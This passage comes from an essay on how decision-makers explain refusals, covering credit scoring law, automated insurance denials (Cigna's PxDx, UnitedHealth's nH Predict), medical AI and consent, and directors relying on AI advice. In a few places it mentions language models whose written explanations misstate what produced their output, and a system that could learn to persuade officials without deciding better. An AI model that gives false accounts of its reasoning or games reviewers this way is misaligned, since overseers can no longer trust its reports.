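When a customer rings the bank to ask why it refused her, a loan officer may read her the list of reasons on his screen. Whether he is giving reasons of his own depends on what he did before she rang. The CFPB's commentary draws similar distinctions. If the score alone led to the refusal, the reasons must come from the score. If she passed on her score but an officer refused her after looking at her record, the reasons must come from what he reviewed, even if the score was based on some of the same facts. If her score was in a grey band and the officer then made the decision, the letter must include reasons from both the score and his review.

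In the first case the officer only passes on the bank's decision. He can truthfully tell her that the bank refused her because of a missed payment, but the missed payment was not his motivating reason, because he made no decision. This is dishonest only if he presents the refusal as his own judgement.

The grey band, where the lender sends scores between 0 and 10 to an officer, is a harder case. Suppose an applicant scores 4, and the officer opens her file and refuses her because she started her job last week. The letter should then cite her new job along with the factors from the score. But if he looks only at the 4 and clicks "refuse", the letter must still give a reason from his assessment, although he never made one. He will probably go back to the file and find a reason, as the caseworker did when the template required one. The experiments with swapped photographs suggest that he may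 find one easily and sincerely believe it was why he refused her.

A loan officer can make a listed reason his own by checking it. Suppose he looks up the applicant's missed payment and finds that she paid two days later, after leaving hospital. If he would approve her on learning this, he is treating missed payments as a reason for his decision rather than just repeating what the list says. He would find it harder to adopt the ranking of the reasons. He may well agree that a short credit history is a reason for caution, but he has no view of his own that it mattered more than her borrowing, because that depends on a comparison group he may never have heard of.

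### When the score is itself the decision

European law has focused more on whether a person decided at all. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the EU since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. The word "solely" gives companies an obvious way to avoid the rule, which is to have an employee approve what the system recommends.

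The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 on a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score, and she asked the agency how it had worked the score out. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but treated the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the banks made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

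The Court wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the bank would owe her an explanation of a calculation it did not know, and the agency that knew the calculation would owe her nothing. The ruling places the duty to explain on whoever has the reasons. Like the causal standard, it identifies the decision by what the outcome depended on, regardless of who signed the refusal. How the ruling applies is less clear if a lender refuses most but not all people with low scores, or if its officers sometimes overrule the score for a good customer.

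In February 2025 the Court considered what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused someone a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Explaining how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not. If the agency claims the details are trade secrets, it must show them to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

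This goes further than the American list. The words "actually applied" exclude a general description of how credit scores work, and the reference to different data suggests an explanation like the one our applicant received, that she could pass with a corrected record and less borrowing. But her right to that explanation comes from GDPR provisions on automated decisions, so a company can still try to avoid the duty by showing that a person was involved.

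Uber closed drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud, and it said that employees in a specialist team had reviewed the cases first. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown this review to be much more than symbolic, partly because Uber had provided no information about the reviewers' qualifications or knowledge. The court therefore treated the decisions before it as automated.

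The court left it to Uber, which had the records, to prove that the review was real, so it did not need to establish what any reviewer had been thinking. The applicant in *Haghshenas*, the Canadian case about the Chinook tool, was in a much weaker position because he had to find a flaw in the refusal himself. An insurer that relies on a doctor's signature to show that a person reviewed a claim could, like Uber, have to prove that the review was real.

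### Human involvement under the newer rules

The more a human reviewer contributes to a decision, the weaker the applicant's rights under Article 22 become, because the decision is no longer solely automated. That would be acceptable if the reviewer could explain the decision to her, but Article 22 does not require him to.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act partly fills this gap. It gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision (Douglas, 2025, *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe’s GDPR*). The right covers decisions that an organisation bases on a high-risk system's output, even if a person made the final choice. The Act classes most credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful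 to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, guard against relying on them too much, interpret their output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. This makes real oversight possible but doesn't ensure that it happens. A loan officer may have an override button and a clear account of the model's weaknesses, and still approve every refusal because his manager expects him to get through 60 files a day.

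Under the Act as adopted in 2024, both articles were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main high-risk rules, including Article 14, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 depends on the same definition of high-risk systems, so someone refused credit now may have to wait for either article to help her. The Commission also proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR to make clear that a company can treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision.

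The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. Lenders no longer need one of the old exceptions to automate most decisions, though stricter limits remain for those that use sensitive data such as health records. Lenders must tell the person about the decision and let her comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it.

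The Act does not define "meaningful", although ministers can make regulations about what counts. As with officials accused of fettering their discretion, a good test is whether an officer has the authority and time to change a decision, and would do so on learning something that undermined the recommendation. A lender could produce evidence of this by checking what its officers did when applicants sent in corrections or new documents. If a lender wrongly persuades the regulator that a quick click was meaningful, the applicant loses the British safeguards too, even though they are meant for people like her who did not get a real human decision.

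### What the applicant needs

Suppose a card company recorded the missed payment by mistake. To contest the refusal, the applicant has to learn that the missed payment counted against her and see the record it came from. She then needs someone at the bank who can correct the record and decide again. She also needs to know how close she was to passing, because in our example the correction only brings her to −22. Otherwise, she might spend weeks getting a letter from the card company and then be refused again.

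A refused applicant may have little use for the loan officer's true motive. Suppose he refused her because he disliked her manner on the telephone, but his letter cites a missed payment. She can gather evidence about the payment, whereas she would have nothing to disprove if he had honestly written "I did not warm to you". If the bank accepts that it must approve her unless it has a valid ground for refusing, she can get the loan by showing that it has none, whatever the officer felt about her. Likewise, if a model rejected her application because of 40 weak correlations, a full account of them would be accurate, but she could hardly argue with any of it.

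This works only if the bank is bound by what it wrote. The benefits claimant whose file contained an unsupported note about fraud could disprove one reason after another without reaching the note that caused the refusals. A lender could prevent this by listing every ground it would rely on and accepting that it must justify any it adds later. The order and number of the reasons would then matter less, because she would know everything she had to answer.

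Motive also matters if it makes the decision unlawful. If the officer refused her because of her ethnicity, disproving the missed payment might get her the loan, but he could go on refusing other people for the same reason. The humanities grantees won their case largely because emails and testimony revealed the reasons for the cancellations that officials had concealed in their letters. Regulators and courts therefore need access to evidence of motive, even if a refused applicant can usually do without it.

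Some grounds for refusal are true but still open to challenge. Our applicant cannot disprove that her credit history is two years long. If she moved to the country two years ago and has 15 years of good records abroad, she can argue that the figure is a poor measure of her experience with credit. An American notice gives her little help, because the lender does not have to explain why the factor counts. Colorado's right to correct the data would not help either, since the data are correct. If the bank runs the score again, the result will be the same. She needs a person who can understand the argument and has the authority to act on it, which is the best reason for requiring human involvement in lending.

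### One standard for people and machines

If applicants mainly need a ground they can contest, it may not matter whether the explanation describes how the model worked. *Thoughts on the Black Box* (Slosser 2022) defends a similar view for public authorities. A caseworker must give the legal basis of a decision so that the person can appeal or apply again, but she isn't expected to describe her brain or how much weight she gave each consideration. Slosser would hold machines to the same standard, "no more, no less", and thinks that demanding their mathematics would miss the purpose of giving reasons. The authority would also remain responsible for the decision and have to answer questions about it in ordinary language.

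Slosser proposes a test modelled on Alan Turing's, in which a judge tries to tell a computer's answers from a person's. A caseworker and a system each draft a decision on the same file. A senior official finalises the decision from the more convincing draft, and the system later learns from the result. The official does not know who wrote which draft, so she cannot defer to the system.

But a convincing draft may still give a false account, as experiments on language models' written reasoning have found. If the official chooses the more convincing draft each time and the system learns from her choices, it may become better at persuading officials without becoming better at deciding. She could reduce the risk by checking both drafts against the file, but that would take much of the time the system was meant to save.

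Douglas objects that after-the-fact explanations of complex models are approximations with no guarantee of accuracy or consistency, so they can mislead a person about why a decision went against her or lead her to trust it without justification. He would allow full automation only with models simple enough to trace from input to output. He also would not automate predictions about matters that depend on people's own choices, and his examples include whether an applicant will default on a car loan.

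Simple models would remove the approximation, but the lender would still have to choose what to tell the applicant. The three-factor formula is about as easy to trace as a model can be, and it still produced two different main reasons. However, anyone who has the formula can redo the arithmetic and see why the two letters differ. With an opaque model, two explanations might differ because they use different comparison groups or because one of them is wrong, and the applicant could not tell which. Douglas's second proposal is harder to apply to lending, because a loan officer who decides without a model also has to predict whether the applicant will repay, and his prediction may be less accurate.

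Slosser is right that nobody needs an account of an officer's neurons, but what led him to decide still matters in law. The CFPB's commentary requires a lender to report the factors scored if the decision came from a formula, and the factors "actually reviewed by the person making the decision" if it came from a person. The same standard therefore already covers decisions by people and by machines, and it requires a true account of both.

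A regulator could also test both in the same way. It could take a sample of refused applications, change the fact that each letter cites, and give the altered files to the model or to a loan officer who has not seen the originals. If removing the missed payment barely changes the model's score, a letter citing it is misleading, however the lender produced it. The regulator would also have to change facts in combination, because the model would still refuse our applicant if only her borrowing or only the missed payment were removed. Testing officers would cost more and need many files, because one officer's decisions vary from day to day.

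Slosser acknowledges several limits to the argument. It suits routine decisions that officials make on paper by comparing a file with past cases, and people may not trust a standard letter once they know that a machine wrote it. It also assumes that the explanations officials give today are good enough, and Slosser concedes that holding machines to the same level could entrench officials' reluctance to go into detail. This seems the most serious limit. In Slosser's example, a refused benefit claimant usually receives standard text that states the rules and says vaguely that her information did not fit the criteria. An American bank that sent such a letter to someone it had refused a credit card would be breaking the law.

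## Doctors who act on machine recommendations

An American lender may refuse a loan based on a score alone, as long as it reports the factors behind the score. Health insurers have less freedom because many states require one of their doctors to review a claim before they refuse it on medical grounds. That doctor usually doesn't meet the patient, unlike the doctor who ordered the treatment, who has to explain to the patient why she recommends it. Either doctor may start from a machine's recommendation.

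### Refusals signed in batches

In 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had persistent bone pain. His own doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D, and a blood test confirmed it. His insurer, Cigna, sent him a letter, signed by one of its medical directors, refusing to pay the $350 bill because the test was not "medically necessary".

ProPublica revealed in 2023 that Cigna handled such claims with a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", which checked each claim against a list of conditions for which Cigna accepted the test or treatment. If the patient's condition was not on the list, the system marked the claim for refusal, and medical directors signed off the refusals in batches without opening the files. "We literally click and submit," said a former Cigna doctor. Over two months in 2022 the directors refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.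 The doctor who signed van Terheyden's letter refused about 60,000 in one month.

Cigna called this reporting biased and incomplete, and said that it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. It added that PxDx "is not powered by AI or an algorithm", in a statement quoted in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025). But a doctor who refuses a claim without opening the file has not judged what the patient needed, whether the software is a language model or, as here, a much simpler list of approved pairs.

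The list is simple enough that an honest explanation would be easy. Cigna could have written that it pays for this test only for certain conditions and that van Terheyden's was not among them. That would meet the causal standard, and he could reply that his doctor had entered the wrong code or that the list was too narrow. The phrase "not medically necessary" above a doctor's signature suggests instead that a doctor had considered his case. Whoever wrote the list presumably used medical judgement, and a medical director who knew how it was written could reasonably defer to its general rule, but she would still have no view on whether that rule suited a man with unexplained bone pain.

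When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no documented deficiency. This reason fails even the justification standard, since he needed the test to document a deficiency. An independent reviewer later found the test necessary, and Cigna paid. Cigna estimated that only 5 per cent of people would appeal against a PxDx refusal.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors did so by approving or denying the claims. Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this reading in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), holding that the promise could not mean that an algorithm decides "so long as a medical director pushes the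 button". At that stage he had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, so he did not find that Cigna's doctors worked this way. He also ruled that three of the six patients could not challenge Cigna's PxDx system, because Cigna had produced evidence that it never used the system on their claims. According to that evidence, patients whose claims are denied through PxDx receive a separate letter giving the codes billed and the coverage policy applied, so they have at least something to check.

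The court had set the trial for November 2027 before the two sides filed *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) in August. In it, they reported that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages and proposed to argue until March 2027 about whether the two remaining plaintiffs may represent everyone affected.

### Predicted discharge dates

UnitedHealth faces a similar lawsuit over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long older patients will need nursing care after they leave hospital. According to the American Council on Science and Health's *The AIgorithm That Said No*, the lawsuit alleges that UnitedHealth ended patients' coverage on the basis of these estimates instead of their doctors' advice. UnitedHealth denies that it uses the tool to decide coverage.

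This dispute also depends on UnitedHealth's promise, in its coverage documents, that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to disclose how the tool works, whether it was designed to replace doctors' decisions, and how the company evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who made recommendations about this care (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). UnitedHealth did not have to hand over the source code, but the staff records may be more useful. If a doctor's pay or job depended on agreeing with the prediction, his agreement would be poor evidence that he had judged the patient ready to leave.

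The court noted a Senate report's finding that UnitedHealth's refusals of such care more than doubled after it began using nH Predict and naviHealth, the company that runs the tool. This fits the patients' account, but UnitedHealth could also have adopted stricter policies at the same time. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, describes posts claiming that the AI has a 90 per cent error rate. This widely repeated figure is weaker evidence. It comes from the patients' complaint and is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed. Very few patients appeal, according to The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithms Decide Who Gets Health Care* (2026), and those who do may have unusually strong cases.

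No court has yet decided whether UnitedHealth's doctors or its software ended the patients' coverage. Under Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the patients have until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent others in the same position, and the case should be ready for trial in December 2027.

### What California requires of the doctor who refuses

California passed a law on this question before either case reached trial. Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, covers AI, algorithms and "other software tools", so an insurer gains little by arguing about which of these it uses. Software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may do that, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.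 California already reserved these refusals for clinicians, and Drozd relied on that older rule, but the new law specifies what the clinician must consider.

Suppose a woman of 78 is recovering from a broken hip. Her insurer's system predicts that she will need 17 days of nursing care. Her doctor asks for 25, because she can't yet climb the stairs to her flat. The insurer's reviewer then finds a note from the previous day in which a physiotherapist recorded that she climbed two flights without help. If the reviewer refuses the extra days because of that note, and would have approved them without it, he has a reason of his own.

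Another reviewer might read the whole of the same file, refuse the request because day 17 has arrived, and cite the physiotherapist's note because the form asks for a clinical reason. He has read everything the law lists, but he is using the note to justify a decision he made for a different reason. The clinician must therefore also be willing to approve the request if the facts about the patient support it, whatever the system predicted.

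The prediction is also weak evidence about any one patient. If 17 days is the median stay for people like her, half of them needed longer. The reviewer needs a fact that indicates which half she belongs to, and her doctor has already offered one.

Even a willing reviewer needs time to check a case. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients’ Cases Too Quickly* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes the work of Debby Day, who reviewed requests for treatment that nurses had already assessed. In one request, a newborn needed an evaluation for epilepsy, but the nurse had listed the mother as the patient. Day corrected the mistake, which would otherwise have led to a refusal. She said her bosses did not want to hear about such errors and told her to work faster. SB 1120 does not set a minimum review time.

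The law also leaves out many patients. Federal law largely prevents states from regulating the private Medicare plans in the UnitedHealth case, and state insurance law mostly does not apply to employers who pay their workers' medical bills directly. The federal agency that runs Medicare told insurers in 2024 that a predicted length of stay cannot by itself justify ending a patient's care.

SB 1120 leaves insurers free to approve care automatically, which makes sense because a patient whose insurer pays has nothing to contest.

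### What a treating doctor has to explain

A patient's consent to treatment is valid only if the patient can understand what the doctor proposes, its risks and benefits, and the reasonable alternatives. This does not obviously require the doctor to explain how she reached her recommendation. Cohen (2020), in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a man with prostate cancer who could have surgery or have doctors monitor the tumour. His doctor recommends surgery and carefully explains the risks of incontinence and erectile dysfunction, but does not mention that she recommended it because an AI system did.

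Cohen concludes that American law generally does not oblige a doctor to tell her patient that an AI system contributed to her recommendation, though the case for disclosure is stronger if the patient asks or if the system had an outsized role in the decision. This is right if consent depends only on understanding the options, since the risk of incontinence is the same whoever suggested the operation. But many patients who hear two reasonable options ask which one the doctor would choose, and follow her answer. They are relying most on her judgement of their case, so they have been misled if she has not made one.

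Professional bodies have begun to ask for more than the law does. In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, advised that a doctor who follows an AI's recommendation should be ready to give a rationale for doing so. Officials using the Home Office tool for immigration cases were asked for reasons only when they disagreed with it. In June 2025 the American Medical Association called for clinical AI tools to give explanations that doctors can interpret and act on, and for an independent body, not the developer, to judge whether they do. It added that an explanation is no substitute for evidence of safety and effectiveness, such as a clinical trial. Under the World Medical Association's statement of October 2025, the physician remains responsible for the final decision. Guidance issued in September 2025 by the Joint Commission,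 which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI recommends that hospitals tell patients when AI directly affects their care.

American law on medical devices rests on a similar idea. *Algorithms Deny Humans Health Care* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) explains that some software is exempt from Food and Drug Administration oversight if a clinician can "independently review the basis" for its output. A doctor who cannot review that basis may still have excellent evidence that the software works, but neither the exemption nor the guidance settles whether she may give that evidence as her reason.

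### Reliability as a reason

Alex John London, a philosopher and bioethicist, argued in 2019 that medicine has long relied on treatments without knowing why they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone discovered how it worked, and they still do not fully understand how lithium steadies people's moods. They have also harmed patients with treatments that made sense in theory. London therefore thinks doctors should care more about whether someone has tested an AI system's accuracy on a specific task than about whether anyone can explain how it works.

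In a 2021 article on trust in medical AI, Durán and Jongsma argue that a doctor can be justified in believing an opaque system's result if the process that produced it is reliable. She can look for signs of reliability, such as careful validation, stable results when conditions vary, and a record of successful use. They also warn that a doctor who is justified in believing a result may not be justified in acting on it.

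The comparison with lithium is helpful but incomplete. Trials of lithium measure whether patients get better, but developers often test an AI system only on whether its answers match doctors' existing diagnoses, which does not show that patients benefit when doctors follow it. Lithium is also the same substance in every hospital, whereas an AI system's accuracy can fall when doctors use it with different patients or a different scanner. A doctor who says that a system is "well tested" therefore has to know roughly what the test measured and which patients it included.

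If she does know, she may have good grounds for letting its judgement replace her own. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that a person should accept another's authority if she will better follow the reasons that apply to her by doing so than by weighing them herself. She should then let the authority's verdict replace those reasons, rather than add it to them, because the authority has already taken them into account.

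Suppose a system reads a certain kind of scan correctly 90 per cent of the time and a doctor 80 per cent. If she follows the system except when she disagrees with it, she always ends up with her own answer and is right only 80 per cent of the time. To gain anything from the system, she has to follow it in some cases where it seems wrong to her.

Raz thought people could defer to an authority and still reject its clear mistakes. If only one of thirty numbers has a decimal fraction, we can see that a whole-number total is wrong without adding them up again. A doctor can also reject a recommendation of prostate surgery for a patient who has no prostate. The system's verdict replaces only the reasons it was based on, so anything the patient tells the doctor that is not in his records still counts.

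Like the deferring caseworker, the doctor can have the system's record of accuracy as her genuine reason, and citing it then meets the causal standard. It meets the endorsement standard if she would stop relying on the system after learning that the accuracy tests were faulty or included nobody like her patient. Whether it meets the justification standard depends on how good those tests were. Trusting their employer's list was not enough to give the medical directors at Cigna a reason of this kind. They would also have needed some idea of how well the list distinguished necessary medical tests from unnecessary ones.

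In work published since 2009, the philosopher Alison Hills distinguishes knowing that something is true from understanding why, which is what deference leaves out. Someone can know that an act is wrong because a reliable friend told her, but if she understands why, she can also explain it in her own words and work out what would follow if the facts were slightly different. Hills is mainly concerned with moral questions, and she accepts that we can properly take most other facts on trust. Her distinction therefore counts more against deferring on what a patient should do about a tumour than on whether a scan shows one.

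The system might recommend surgery for Cohen's patient because it slightly improves his chance of surviving for ten years. But he is 70 and would accept a somewhat greater risk of dying to avoid incontinence. A doctor who knows only that the system recommends surgery cannot tell whether the recommendation suits this patient. A doctor who understands the trade-off can see that it probably does not, and can explain why.

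A doctor can explain why she recommends an operation without knowing how the system calculated the patient's chance of survival. Doctors who prescribe lithium cannot explain how it works either, but they can tell patients how often it helps, what harm it may do and why they think it suits them. The system can give a reliable estimate of the surgical patient's chance of survival without being a reliable guide to how much incontinence should matter to him. If its only output is the word "surgery", the doctor cannot separate the estimate of survival from the judgment about incontinence, and the system's accuracy in predicting survival gives her only part of a reason to recommend the operation.

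### What a positive flag means

Even for a purely factual question, a doctor can easily misstate what an accurate system has told her. Suppose a hospital uses a system to check routine chest X-rays for a disease that 1 per cent of its patients have. The system flags 90 per cent of patients who have the disease (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95 per cent of those who do not (its specificity). For 10,000 patients, the results would on average be:

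| | Have the disease | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 585 people flagged, 90 (about 15 per cent) have the disease. Most flags are false alarms because there are far more healthy patients than sick ones, so 5 per cent of the healthy is more people than 90 per cent of the sick.

A flag raises a patient's chance of having the disease from 1 to 15 per cent. That is a good reason for a further test if the test is fairly safe, but it is not enough for a diagnosis. Suppose the hospital offers a CT scan that detects 95 per cent of cases, correctly clears 98 per cent of healthy people, and makes mistakes unrelated to those of the first system. Among the flagged patients, the scan would pick out about 86 of the 90 who are sick and 10 of the 495 who are healthy. A patient with two positive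 results would then have about a 90 per cent chance of having the disease.

The chance that a flagged patient is ill also depends on how common the disease is where the doctor works. In a specialist clinic where 20 per cent of patients have the disease, the same system would flag 1,800 sick people and 400 healthy ones out of every 10,000 patients, so the chance would be 82 per cent. "The system is 90 per cent accurate" would therefore be a poor explanation in either place, because it leaves out how common the disease is.

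An honest doctor at the first hospital could say, "A program that checks X-rays flagged yours. About 15 in 100 people it flags have this disease, and a CT scan should tell us whether you do." If she cannot see anything wrong on the X-ray herself, she could say that too. This is her real reason for recommending the scan, because she would withdraw the recommendation if the flag turned out to belong to another patient. The figures also support the recommendation. The patient learns that he probably does not have the disease, which may affect how much risk he will accept to find out.

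She might instead look through his notes for clinical details that support the flag. He has complained of tiredness, he used to smoke, and his uncle had a lung disease. She tells him that his symptoms and family history make her worried about his lungs. Every detail is true, and the explanation sounds more medical than a percentage, but she knew all of it last month and did not order a scan.

The story fails the causal standard, because the flag led her to recommend the scan. It may meet the justification standard if those facts alone would warrant a scan, though she would then have to explain why she has not scanned her other tired former smokers. To see whether it meets the endorsement standard, suppose the patient replies that he is tired because he has a new baby, and that his uncle's illness came from working with asbestos. If she still wants the scan because of the flag, he has wasted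 his effort answering reasons that made no difference. Worse, he may decline the scan because he thinks he has explained the problem away.

The doctor may also persuade herself, from the patient's tiredness, smoking and uncle, that the disease is much more likely than 15 per cent. Whether these details should raise her estimate depends on what information the system already had. If tiredness is twice as common among people with the disease, and the system had no information about it, then his tiredness raises the chance from 15 to about 26 per cent, as long as tiredness does not also make the flag more likely. It is then a reason of her own, even though she looked for it only after seeing the flag. But if the system had already used the same notes, she would be counting the tiredness twice, which is the mistake Raz warned against.

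### In defence of after-the-fact explanations

Some medical systems come with a second program meant to show what influenced the result. For an X-ray, it may produce a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the image that most influenced the result. Researchers call such output a post-hoc explanation. It explains the system's result, so a doctor who uses one is not necessarily offering a post hoc rationalization of her own decision.

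Critics in medicine share Douglas's objection that these accounts only approximate what the system did. Babic and co-authors called them "fool's gold" in 2021 because they give users a false sense of understanding the system. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has pointed out that a completely faithful explanation would be equal to the original model, so nobody would need the original. She also objects that a saliency map shows which parts of an image a system uses but not how it uses them.

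Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that post-hoc explanations are approximate but consider them useful. Such explanations can help a doctor predict how a system's output would change if the patient's data changed, which gives her some idea of how much to rely on it. They can also improve results. In one study, saliency maps made radiologists working with AI 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions. Finally, they can help doctors justify decisions, since human experts' explanations often don't match how they reached their judgements either, and we rely on those anyway.

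Hatherley and colleagues argue in a footnote that a good justification need not match the actual reason for a decision. They imagine a manager who rejects an improvement to his organisation's computer systems, citing a lack of money, when he is really worried about how the change would affect his own role. If the organisation does lack the money, his justification is still a good one.

This is correct under the justification standard but fails the causal standard. Hatherley and colleagues themselves explain why it also fails the endorsement standard. They write that the manager's justification cannot reliably guide action because finding the money would not change his decision. An employee who spent months raising the money would be in the same position as the patient who explained his tiredness.

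Unlike the manager, a doctor using a saliency map can be sincere. Suppose the map highlights a spot in the lower lung, where she finds a small round shadow that she had missed, and she orders a CT scan because of that shadow. The shadow is then her own reason, like the income gap that the caseworker checked on page 4, even if the map misrepresents how the system reached its result.

Suppose she looks at the highlighted spot and sees nothing unusual. If she writes "suspicious shadow in the lower lung", she is reporting the map as though it were her own observation, and a surgeon who reads her note may count it as a second opinion that agrees with the system. She could truthfully write that the system flagged the X-ray, that the map highlighted the lower lung, and that she saw nothing unusual there herself. The flag may still be a good enough reason for the scan.

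Hatherley and colleagues also recommend combining these maps with what Theunissen and Browning call "institutional explanations", which cover who built a system, how they designed it and how they tried to avoid bias. Hatherley and colleagues would add information about the system's reliability, training data and known weaknesses. A doctor who defers to the system needs this information more than the map, because she can use it to judge when to stop deferring. For instance, if the developers tested the system on few people with lung scars from tuberculosis, she should not quote the 15 per cent figure to a patient with such scars.

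## Company directors who rely on AI advice

Company directors can close a factory or sell the whole business without giving reasons to most of the people affected, whereas a doctor who relies on a well-tested AI system still has to tell her patient why she recommends an operation. The law usually requires directors to be loyal to the company and to inform themselves properly, but leaves the choice to them. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, courts apply the business judgment rule, presuming that directors decided on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were acting in the company's best interests.

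This is less demanding than the justification standard, because directors may decide for poor reasons if they prepared properly. But they cannot defend a decision with good reasons they found afterwards.

### Two hours to sell a company

In 1980 Jerome Van Gorkom, chief executive of the railcar-leasing company Trans Union, was nearing retirement and looking for a buyer. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Justice Horsey, writing for the majority of Delaware's Supreme Court, described how Van Gorkom chose a price. The finance department had calculated that a buyer who borrowed the money and repaid it from Trans Union's earnings could easily afford $50 a share but would struggle at $60. Nobody had worked out what the company was worth when Van Gorkom chose $55 and proposed it to Jay Pritzker, a takeover specialist he knew socially.

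Pritzker wanted an answer within three days, so Van Gorkom called a board meeting for the next day, a Saturday. He spoke for 20 minutes, without telling the directors that he had suggested the price himself or how he had arrived at it. The directors received copies of the agreement too late to study them. The finance chief said $55 was at the low end of a fair range, but added that his staff had been "trying to search for ways to justify a price" rather than valuing the shares. The board approved the sale after about two hours. Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening at a party for the opening of the opera season, and neither he nor any other director had read it.

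The court held that the directors had been grossly negligent. They had pointed out that $55 was 45 per cent above the market price of $38, and this may well have been why they agreed. If so, their reason met the causal standard. But a premium over the market price does not show what a company is worth, and the directors had no valuation to compare the offer with.

The directors also relied on what they had learned in the four months after the meeting. The court rejected this "post hoc approach" and judged the September decision on the information available at the time. It accepted, however, that a properly informed decision later could have repaired the first one. The same restriction applies to American agencies under the *Chenery* rule.

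The court did not examine the directors' real motives, which it considered irrelevant because nobody had accused them of fraud or self-dealing.

### Whether an AI system counts as an adviser

Under Section 141(e) of Delaware's company law, quoted in *AI In The C-Suite* (2026), directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on information from the company's officers, employees or board committees. They are also protected when they rely on anyone else the company selected with reasonable care, on matters they reasonably believe are within that person's expertise. Trans Union's directors invoked this section too. The court replied that a report must be relevant to the decision and deserve "good faith, not blind, reliance", and that a few questions would have revealed how little Van Gorkom and the finance chief knew about the price.

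An AI system is not an officer, an employee or, on an ordinary reading, a person. California's version of the rule also lists the people directors may rely on, and JD Supra raises the same question about it. A board could avoid the problem by having its finance director examine the AI's analysis and present it as her own report. The directors would then be relying on an officer, as the statute allows. But if she only puts her name on the analysis, she adds no human judgement to it, and directors who know this will find it hard to show good faith.

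Directors who fall outside section 141(e) lose a special protection but do not necessarily break the law. Calculators and search engines are not persons either, yet directors may use them and still argue that their decision was informed. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) likewise suggests that directors who use AI to monitor the company need not understand how the AI works internally, but must make a good-faith effort to validate and supervise it.

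Langenbucher (2025), in *Ownership and Trust*, argues that a board can keep its authority even when it uses a system that nobody can explain. She imagines the directors of a drug company deciding whether to invest in research based on protein structures predicted by AlphaFold, an AI system. They need to know how reliable the predictions are and what it would cost to check them, but not how AlphaFold produced them. They can then weigh the possible profit against the cost of a mistake, as they do with any uncertain investment. Directors can't treat the law this way. If a bank's board installs an opaque lending model that might discriminate against women, it may not simply weigh the expected profits against the cost of being sued.

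A harder problem is that the rules on advisers assume directors can have a conversation with the adviser. In a presentation, Langenbucher (2025) listed some of the rules' assumptions, including that directors can ask an expert to explain the advice and can discuss it critically. A director can also question a chatbot and may learn a lot from its answers. But as the experiments with planted hints showed, a model's explanation can leave out what produced its recommendation, so the director needs to be able to check the answers against something else.

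### Germany's four conditions

German courts have described in more detail what directors must do before they rely on an expert. In the ISION case, which the Federal Court of Justice decided in 2011, a company's management raised capital through an unusual arrangement involving borrowed shares. A law firm had approved the plan, and one of the firm's partners sat on the company's supervisory board. The plan was unlawful, and the court did not accept the managers' defence that they had trusted the lawyers.

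*Beratung der Geschäftsleitung durch Spezialisten als Ausweg aus der Haftung?* (Strohn, 2012) sets out the court's conditions. Directors must give the adviser a full account of the company's situation and the necessary documents. The adviser must be independent and professionally qualified to answer the question. The directors must then carefully check whether the advice is plausible. Directors who meet these conditions are not liable, even if the advice is wrong. In an earlier case, the court cleared a manager who kept making payments after an auditor wrongly told him that his company was solvent.

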